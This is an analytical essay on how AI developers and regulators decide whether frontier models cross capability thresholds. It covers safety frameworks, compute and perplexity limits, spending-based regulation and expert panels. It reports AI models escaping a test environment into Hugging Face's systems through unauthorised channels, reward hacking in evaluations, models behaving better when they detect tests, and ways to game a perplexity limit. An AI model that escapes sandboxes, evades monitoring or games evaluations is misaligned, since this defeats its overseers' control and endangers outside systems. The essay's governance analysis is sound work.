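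In late May, OpenAI made its *Frontier Governance Framework* the company's official framework under the Californian law, so a similar complaint would now depend on that document. OpenAI said that the older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond its legal duties. The change makes the company's legal commitments clearer, but it may also mean that a developer can break a promise in its better-known safety policy without breaking the law.

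### What the Hugging Face incident changed

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its summary, OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a research model available only to its own staff and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use and did things that conflicted with the goals of their tasks.

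The incident made it harder to defend the condition that OpenAI had relied on in February. OpenAI's framework lists a cyberattack without human direction as an example of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's models had now done something very close to that. This does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. But a developer might want safeguards against misalignment before it is sure that a model can act alone, because the first clear evidence of autonomy may be an incident.

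OpenAI soon extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the internal uses it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or test in which a model used tools. In August, it said it now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. Automated systems look for signs of unauthorised activity. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The rule is based on a model's general capability and use of tools, so OpenAI can apply it without first deciding whether the model has long-range autonomy.

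The incident also started a dispute about OpenAI's higher cyber threshold, called Critical. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

In late July, Fortune (2026) asked outside experts whether the models had met this standard. One said that "a plain reading of it would say yes", because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But Fortune reported that the standard's vague wording left room for dispute. One successful attack does not show that a model can find flaws of every severity or break into many critical systems. The second condition fits the incident better, but people could still disagree about whether the strategy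 was new and whether Hugging Face's systems were well defended.

The models were also working as a group, which complicates the dispute because the framework describes what "a model" can do. If several models achieve together what none could do alone, it is unclear whether any of them has crossed the threshold. A developer could treat the group as one system, which would make sense if an attacker could also run many copies. The developer would then have to decide how many copies to test, and for how long.

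OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the Critical level. It said it was conducting a review with external advisers and oversight from the board's safety committee. It brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently, and said that no model planned for an upcoming release had taken part in the attack (OpenAI, 2026). This was more outside scrutiny than in the earlier cases, but the independent assessment covered what the models did, and OpenAI kept for itself the decision on whether they had crossed a threshold.

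OpenAI later indirectly indicated that it had not designated the models in the July incident as Critical. On 7 August, it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and not at Critical. On 1 September, it called a different model, Astra, the first it was designating as Critical. At least one expert, however, thought the threshold's wording plainly covered the models in the July incident.

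### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

After a few days of promising test results, OpenAI provisionally concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused some work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that carries out a series of actions by itself. OpenAI published its final determination 25 days after the announcement, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

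By then OpenAI had more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

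This is far stronger evidence than a staff survey. Because nobody knew about the flaws, the model also cannot have been repeating something from its training data. OpenAI still had to use judgement to reach its conclusion from these results. It said the evidence taken together showed that Astra met the Critical threshold, but it did not say which of the two conditions the model had met. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but a sceptic could ask whether they amount to "many" critical systems, and whether a few serious flaws show that a model can find flaws of every severity.

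OpenAI also explained the threshold in simpler words that are slightly easier to satisfy. Its summary describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's wording, "without human intervention", is stricter, because a person might intervene once or twice without guiding every step. The summary also leaves out the words about severity, although the full definition appears further down the same page. The looser reading was more cautious here, because OpenAI was declaring that its model had crossed the threshold. In another case, a developer could use the same freedom to read the words more strictly and find that its model was below the threshold.

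The determination had less effect on Astra's development than the framework might suggest. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training in August, before it had made a final determination, but did not stop all work on Astra. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. There was therefore no period in which OpenAI had formally declared Astra Critical but not yet declared its safeguards sufficient, so the rule on halting development never applied.

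There is a good argument for this order, because a developer that waited for a final determination before strengthening its security would leave a dangerous model poorly guarded in the meantime. OpenAI acted before it was certain, and its pauses were a sacrifice. But it also controlled the timing of both decisions, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the determination took 25 days because the testing required it or because the safeguards were not ready sooner.

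OpenAI also published some evidence about the safeguards. In a test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after targets outside its task in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It now said safeguards for a model with Astra's abilities had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people, both during development and after release. This settled whether such models needed misalignment safeguards.

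OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, two days after the determination. That left little time to challenge the company's reasoning before the model reached the public. A challenger would probably have focused on the safeguards, since OpenAI had already accepted that the model had crossed the threshold. To argue that a 91.5% refusal rate was too low, for instance, they would have needed to know how hard the requests were and what the other layers of protection would catch.

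### The Commerce Department and Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took action against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic objected, and the two sides settled the dispute by negotiation. This was the only one of the five disputes in which a government, rather than the developer or an outside critic, forced a decision.

The dispute was about safeguards as much as capability, so evidence about capability alone may have been of little use. If officials fear that someone will get past a model's filters, for example, the developer has to show how the filters perform against determined attackers, and the officials have to say how many failures they would accept. Showing that the model falls just short of replacing an expert won't reassure them.

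Negotiation suits such a dispute in some ways, because the two sides can change the safeguards without agreeing on whether the model crossed the threshold. But a settlement can leave that question unresolved, and its terms may depend on what each side wanted at the time. A court's published reasons can give more guidance to the next developer with a similar model.

| Dispute | What was unclear | Main evidence | Who objected | Who decided, and when | Published reasons |
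|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Whether it could "significantly help" a novice make a weapon | A small trial and other tests | Greenblatt, about a change to the security standard | Anthropic, on the day of release in May 2025, without finding a crossing | It could not rule out that the model was over the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Whether they could "fully automate" a junior researcher's work | Automated tests, and surveys of 18 and 16 staff | Anthropic itself later called its assessments too subjective | Anthropic, by each release, in November 2025 and February 2026 | None of the staff surveyed thought the model could replace a junior researcher |
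| GPT-5.3-Codex | Whether misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy | The wording of the framework | The Midas Project, within five days of release | OpenAI applied its own reading at release in February 2026 | The framework was ambiguous, and OpenAI had meant the narrower duty |
| GPT-6 Astra | Whether it met either condition for Critical | Tests on known and unknown software flaws | Nobody forced the issue; OpenAI raised it | OpenAI, 25 days after its first announcement in August 2026 | The evidence as a whole showed that Astra was Critical |
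| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Whether the safeguards were adequate, as well as what the models could do | Arguments about both capability and safeguards | The Commerce Department, and Anthropic in reply | The two sides, by negotiation after the action in June 2026 | A settlement, not a ruling on the threshold |

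## Can a fixed definition settle the question?

In most of these disputes, the developer interpreted its own wording after it had built the model. A number fixed in advance leaves much less to interpret. If OpenAI had defined its Critical level as a score of 80% on a named cybersecurity test, it could have announced on the day the test finished whether Astra had reached that level, and outsiders could have checked the score.

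A developer that knows the number can also arrange stronger safeguards before it starts an expensive training run. Two companies with the same result get the same answer, which is hard to guarantee when each asks its own staff what "significantly" means. A number gives assessors some protection too, because a chief executive who wants to release a model will find it harder to make them report 85% as 75% than to press them to read a word generously.

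### When is a precise rule worth writing?

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave the usual economic answer in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule allows before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard allows afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, both for courts and for people who have to guess how a court will decide.

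Whether a rule or a standard takes less effort depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard takes 10 to write and 10 to apply. After n cases, the rule has taken 100 + n units and the standard 10 + 10n. The totals are equal at ten cases, and after that the rule takes less effort.

Developers have so far had only a handful of serious disputes about particular models, which favours a standard. The case for a rule should get stronger as more companies build powerful models. But that calculation holds only if lawmakers write the rule once. If AI changes so fast that they have to rewrite it every year, they need more than ten cases a year to justify the work. The cases also have to be similar, and a 2023 chat model has little in common with a system that can spend days breaking into computers.

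Kaplow also distinguished precision from simplicity. A precise rule can be complex, such as a speed limit that varies with the weather, the road and the type of vehicle. So even if a single number fits AI models badly, a more detailed rule might still work.

### Counting operations

Most numerical thresholds now in law are based on the number of operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, that number is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. Neither the parameter count nor the token count depends on anyone's opinion of the model.

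Article 51 of the EU's AI Act uses such a number, but not as the final test. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for models with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is about as hard to apply as "significantly helps". The Act therefore presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also put a model trained with fewer operations in the category, based on factors such as its test results and number of users, and it can change the 10^25 figure.

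American measures have used a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's act defines a frontier model by the same figure and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU, California gives developers no way to argue that a model above the threshold is harmless.

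Two models from 2024 show how a threshold based on training compute can fail. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, its model beat Meta's on most measures, so by those results the EU's presumption covers the weaker model and leaves out the stronger one.

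Over-inclusion, where a threshold covers models that pose little danger, becomes a bigger problem as computing gets cheaper. The research organisation Epoch AI projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about ten models would be above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 would be well behind the frontier. They wouldn't necessarily be safe, since a model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous when many others can too. But a regulator with enough staff to assess ten models carefully can't do the same for 200.

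By the end of 2026, missing dangerous models (under-inclusion) looked like the more urgent problem. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, stated that most Claude models released that year, including ones that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Any model below that figure would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even if it were the most capable in the world. Anthropic could still have duties under the act because of another, larger model.

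Better training methods explain part of this. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering that ability, but they would have to raise it to keep the number of covered models manageable.

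*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a model would no longer be covered once a training run was more than ten times larger than its own, even if the model was still dangerous.

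*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggests that regulators use training compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and choose safeguards based on other evidence. I think this is the best use of compute, but it means that compute can't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Ways around the count

A developer can also keep a capable model under a compute threshold by, for example, using distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. The EU counts the operations used to generate those answers toward the small model's total, but normally not the much larger number used to train the "teacher" model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

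Another way is to improve somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 2 × 10^25 operations, the company could use 6 × 10^24 on further training, nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's entire training compute, and stay below that limit. A regulator could lower the fraction, but some changes to a model's behaviour take very little computing. The regulator could instead ask whether the modified model is much better at dangerous tasks, but that requires the kind of judgement the number was supposed to replace.

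Training compute also excludes the computation done when people use the model. Many models now do better if they can reason for longer before they answer, and a user can run hundreds of copies at once, but neither adds to the training total. The EU's act also largely exempts models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, although the July attack on Hugging Face mainly involved a model that OpenAI had never released.

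### A limit based on prediction

Compute measures what goes into a model. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on something closer to what comes out. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI reports its logarithm, log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss. If a text has N tokens and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens that actually came next, then

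log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. They add up to 2.30, and dividing by three gives a log-perplexity of 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely options. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of zero.

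Pachocki gave values for several generations of OpenAI's models. The third column converts each value into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
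| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" on open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but he expects it to be transformative |

Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, and Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear at 0.68. That uncertainty is part of his argument, because a developer can only test for dangers it has thought of. Popular tests also become useless once models score close to 100%, while perplexity has stayed informative from GPT-2 to the present. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until people have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning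 a model writes down.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a measure because it reflects improvements in training methods. A model that reaches 0.70 gets the same score even if it used a tenth of the usual compute. A METR employee, speaking for himself, made a similar point in comments collected by the newsletter thezvi, saying that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

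A perplexity limit also avoids a difficult question in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is how much of an acceleration is due to AI. Pachocki worries about such an acceleration too, and thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in training as soon as 2027. But the limit would apply in the same way whether people or models had made those advances.

On 30 November, OpenAI followed this with a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and the most promising basis for shared thresholds when used alongside other evaluations. They said the criteria for passing the first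 threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models.

Perplexity is a strange way to measure how smart a model is relative to people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By that comparison, AI had passed humans before ChatGPT existed. A limit "relative to people" would have to be based on other tests, though perplexity might serve as an early warning.

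The larger gap in the proposal is how a limit would end. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. If the companies agreed to stop at 0.70, they would know when to stop, but they could then disagree about whether their monitoring was good enough to continue. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". A fixed number would therefore leave a vague question about when to resume, although developers would at least be stopped while they argued about it.

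### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki himself listed four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Comparing companies' models is hard, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. The model in the example above gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 10%. If another company's model gives the same text the same probability but divides it into four tokens, its log-perplexity is 2.30 / 4, or 0.58. It would cross a limit of 0.68 that the first model would not, even though it predicts the text no better. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a way to correct for this. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman,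 suggested counting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI's values come from its own internal code, and Pachocki acknowledges that this makes them a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of those models' training data. Another company's code would give different values. Microsoft could publish a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because OpenAI let it use the same text and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. A shared limit would need a text that every company could test on but none could train on, so a trusted body would probably have to keep it secret.

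The most serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code or behaving well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

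Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on the capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

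GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because it learned to reason before answering. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's published values show the same pattern, and thezvi observes that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

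Pachocki partly answers this by treating pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and later training as a way to bring them out. If he is right, perplexity indicates what a model could eventually do, which is arguably what a cautious developer should worry about. But the difference between GPT-4o and o1 suggests that bringing out an ability can matter as much as creating it. If a threshold is meant to show whether a particular model can help someone attack a power grid today, a measure that can't distinguish those two models is not enough.

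Even in pretraining, the less accurate of two models can have the better score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets better perplexity only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. For example, if two models answer four yes-or-no questions, one might give each of its answers a probability of 60% and get two right, while the other gives each of its answers 95% and gets three right. The second model is more accurate, but its one confident mistake raises its log-perplexity to 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the first, where lower is better.

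Even a perfect predictor can't always know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large", so the loss has a floor above zero. Because that floor is unknown, we can't tell how much of the avoidable error a step towards the limit removes. If the floor for OpenAI's text is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a second limit would be even harder to place than the first.

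There are also doubts about the trend itself. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph could come from how the company measured it, though thezvi doubts this. The newsletter also questions how much of the jump in mathematical ability came from lower perplexity, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

### When the measure becomes a target

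All of this evidence comes from a period when developers wanted low perplexity and had no reason to manipulate it. A limit would give them a reason. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) describes an example from France, where many labour regulations begin at 50 employees and an unusually large number of companies have just under 50.

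An AI developer near a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is, which is usually easier than making a model look better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of one in a million, which has a negative logarithm of 13.8. If the model otherwise has a log-perplexity of 0.68, its overall value becomes 0.99 × 0.68 + 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.81. This moves it from Pachocki's window of unknown dangers to roughly the level of Microsoft's model, even though it has lost almost nothing except the ability to write words containing a Z.

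A regulator would probably notice a missing letter. It would have more trouble with a developer that left out some obscure kind of text and said this was to save money. A company could also obey the limit honestly and put its effort into reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. Kaplan worries about this substitution. If the rewards are flawed, a model can learn to raise its score instead of doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to do in METR's tests.

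IT之家 reports some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. On Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. If size caused the improvement, a perplexity limit might lead developers to choose smaller models that behave worse. But Kaplan warns that newer models are also better at recognising tests, so the scores may partly reflect models behaving better only when they detect a test.

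Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down. They point out it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. I find that persuasive for a pause of a few months, when developers have little time to redesign their training around the limit, but less so for a permanent threshold, which would give them years to do it.

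### Several indicators and scheduled revision

One response to Goodhart's law is to use several measures at once, since a developer will find it harder to manipulate all of them. Pachocki proposed using "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would include capability indexes measured after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also bring in outside auditors and have developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) similarly outlines legislation that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier.

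Regulators who use several measures need a rule for combining them. Suppose they use five independent tests, each of which wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If one flag is enough to stop a model, they will stop 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of harmless models. If all five tests have to agree, they will stop almost no harmless models, but a developer could avoid being stopped by manipulating just one test. Requiring three flags out of five, or weighting the tests by importance, would be a sensible compromise. Kaplow would still call the result a rule if regulators chose the weights in advance, but if they chose them after seeing a model's scores, they would again be making a judgement about that model.

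Lawmakers can also plan to revise the numbers. California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. A fixed date prevents anyone from timing a revision to suit their own model. But developers can build several new models between annual reviews. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its graph of 22 November already included GPT-6.2 Astra and a newer, unreleased model.

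Revision also reopens the original argument, at a time when everyone knows whose models are near the line. Agreeing on a formula for revisions could limit this. For example, the threshold might fall by a set fraction each year unless new evidence showed that training methods had improved more slowly. That would keep the rule predictable, but the fraction would be a forecast, and somebody would have to decide what to do when it turned out to be wrong. A formula also wouldn't show whether the measure still tracks the danger. Microsoft and OpenAI once reportedly defined artificial general intelligence by $100 billion in profit. Adjusting that figure for inflation would be easy, but it wouldn't make profit a better measure of intelligence.

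### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose instead applying the rules to companies that develop frontier AI on a large scale, identified by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. These companies would have to meet their obligations regardless of which of their models had crossed which line.

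This avoids many of the problems with compute and perplexity. A company can't escape the rules by distilling a model or moving its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because both count as spending. Accountants already know how to audit a budget. The rules can also cover what a company does between releases, such as how it protects its model weights and how its staff use its newest systems. That matters because the most capable models may be ones that outsiders can't test. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss curve included three unreleased models, and that the one from November was considerably more capable than its best public model.

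A spending threshold has weaknesses too. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a company that learned from other people's discoveries might build a dangerous model while spending far less. A large company might move some of its research to a subsidiary or a partner, though lawmakers can address this by counting related companies together, as California does with revenue. Some companies would no doubt keep their spending at $990 million, like the French firms that stay at 49 employees. I think this matters less than it does for a threshold on models, because a company competing at the frontier would find it hard to cut its budget enough to stay below the limit.

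Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best for duties that every large developer should have all the time, such as publishing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. It works less well for the most burdensome measures. Few people would want a company to stop all training just because it had spent $1 billion, or to put weapons filters designed for its strongest model on a small translation tool. A company's budget doesn't show which of its models need those measures, so someone still has to decide.

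## How can a panel of experts turn disagreement into a verdict?

If neither a test score nor a company's budget can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer or regulator can ask a panel of experts to decide. A panel will always produce an answer if its rules require one. How much to trust that answer depends on who sits on the panel, the exact question they are asked, what evidence they see, whether they vote or give probabilities, and how many must agree.

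### Members, question and evidence

Whoever chooses a panel's members can strongly influence its verdict. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. People outside the private sector tended to agree that training compute should help identify models for closer scrutiny (0.79 on average), while people in the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17). Those in the private sector were also less worried that weak tests make capability thresholds hard to apply (0.67, compared with 1.46). Only about a fifth of the respondents came from the private sector, so these averages are rough. But on a panel of nine, replacing two members could reverse the majority.

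Of the 98 statements, respondents most disliked the idea that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also opposed governments setting them alone (−0.42). A panel appointed by several parties would fit these views better than one appointed by the developer.

The wording of the question put to a panel matters as much as the panel's membership. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panelists would describe AI progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23% of them would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute later corrected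 its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

A panel judging a weapons threshold could run into the same confusion. One member might consider whether the model significantly helps a novice, another whether most biologists would say it does, and a third whether the developer should add safeguards. Their votes could then differ even if they agreed on the answers to all three questions.

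Gekker and colleagues advise test designers to find out first whether experts will interpret the results or a score will trigger the decision automatically. An automatic rule needs only the score, but a panel also needs records of the attempts, because a model that nearly succeeded and one that never understood the task can both score zero.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for asking several people goes back to the French philosopher Condorcet. His jury theorem of 1785 applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

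For nine members who are each right with probability p, the chance that at least five are right is

P = Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), for k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. If p is 0.65, the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are 0.219, 0.272, 0.216, 0.100 and 0.021. They add up to about 83%. Three such members would reach 72%, and 25 would reach 94%.

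The same arithmetic works against a panel whose members are usually wrong. If each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of nine is right about 38% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further. Experts can be right less than half the time on a misleading question, for instance when a model hides an ability that they would all expect the tests to reveal.

Adding members can also make a panel less accurate if they know less than the existing ones. Three members who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time. Adding two who are each right 55% of the time lowers that to 85%. A small panel of the best specialists would therefore do better, if anyone could identify them in advance.

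Requiring more than a simple majority changes which mistakes a panel makes. Suppose seven of the nine members, each right 65% of the time, have to agree before the panel declares a crossing. The panel will wrongly declare a crossing for only about 1% of models that haven't crossed the threshold, but it will recognise only 34% of those that have. If a model instead needs seven votes to be cleared, the panel will rarely clear a dangerous model but will often fail to clear a safe one.

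### When the members share their mistakes

A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in the sense Condorcet's jury theorem requires. Members who never speak to each other may have read the same misleading report or learned the same method from the same teachers. The encyclopedia calls such influences common causes, and they usually make people right or wrong together.

Suppose all nine members rely on one set of tests. In 80% of cases the tests are informative, and each member is right 75% of the time. In the other 20% the testers have failed to bring out what the model can do, and each member is right only 25% of the time. Each member is right 65% of the time overall (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%), but the majority is right 77% of the time, instead of the 83% it would reach if members made their errors independently. Even a panel of thousands could not get above 80%, because about three-quarters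 of its members would be wrong whenever the tests failed.

Deference to a respected colleague can do more damage. Suppose each of nine members is right 65% of the time when judging independently, but eight of them each have a 50% chance of copying the ninth's vote instead. The majority is then right about 67% of the time, so the other eight add almost nothing. Apart from any financial interests, members with the same employer may defer to the same senior scientist and share the same internal assumptions.

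Shared evidence is a particular problem in AI. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a small number of sources. Nine panelists from nine universities might therefore all rely on the same few measurements. A second team of testers using its own methods could add more than several extra panelists would.

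Discussion makes panel members less independent but gives them more information. A virologist can explain why a step that looks easy in theory usually fails, and a programmer can point out that the testers never gave the model a search tool. A sensible compromise is for members to record a private judgement first and talk afterwards.

### When there is no right answer to find

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who sits on the panel or how they vote. "Would a fifth of novices complete the core laboratory tasks with this model?" has such an answer even if nobody runs the trial, but "Is that significant help?" may not have one in a borderline case. If it doesn't, it is meaningless to say that a member is right 65% of the time, and a vote of six to three shows only how nine people use the word "significant". A larger panel would measure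 that usage more precisely without getting closer to a fact about the model. Even if the word has an exact but hidden boundary, a biologist has no evident advantage over chance in locating it.

People can create a correct answer by agreeing beforehand on a definition of the threshold, such as a doubling of novices' success rate. The encyclopedia allows for such socially constructed facts, provided that people construct them before the decision.

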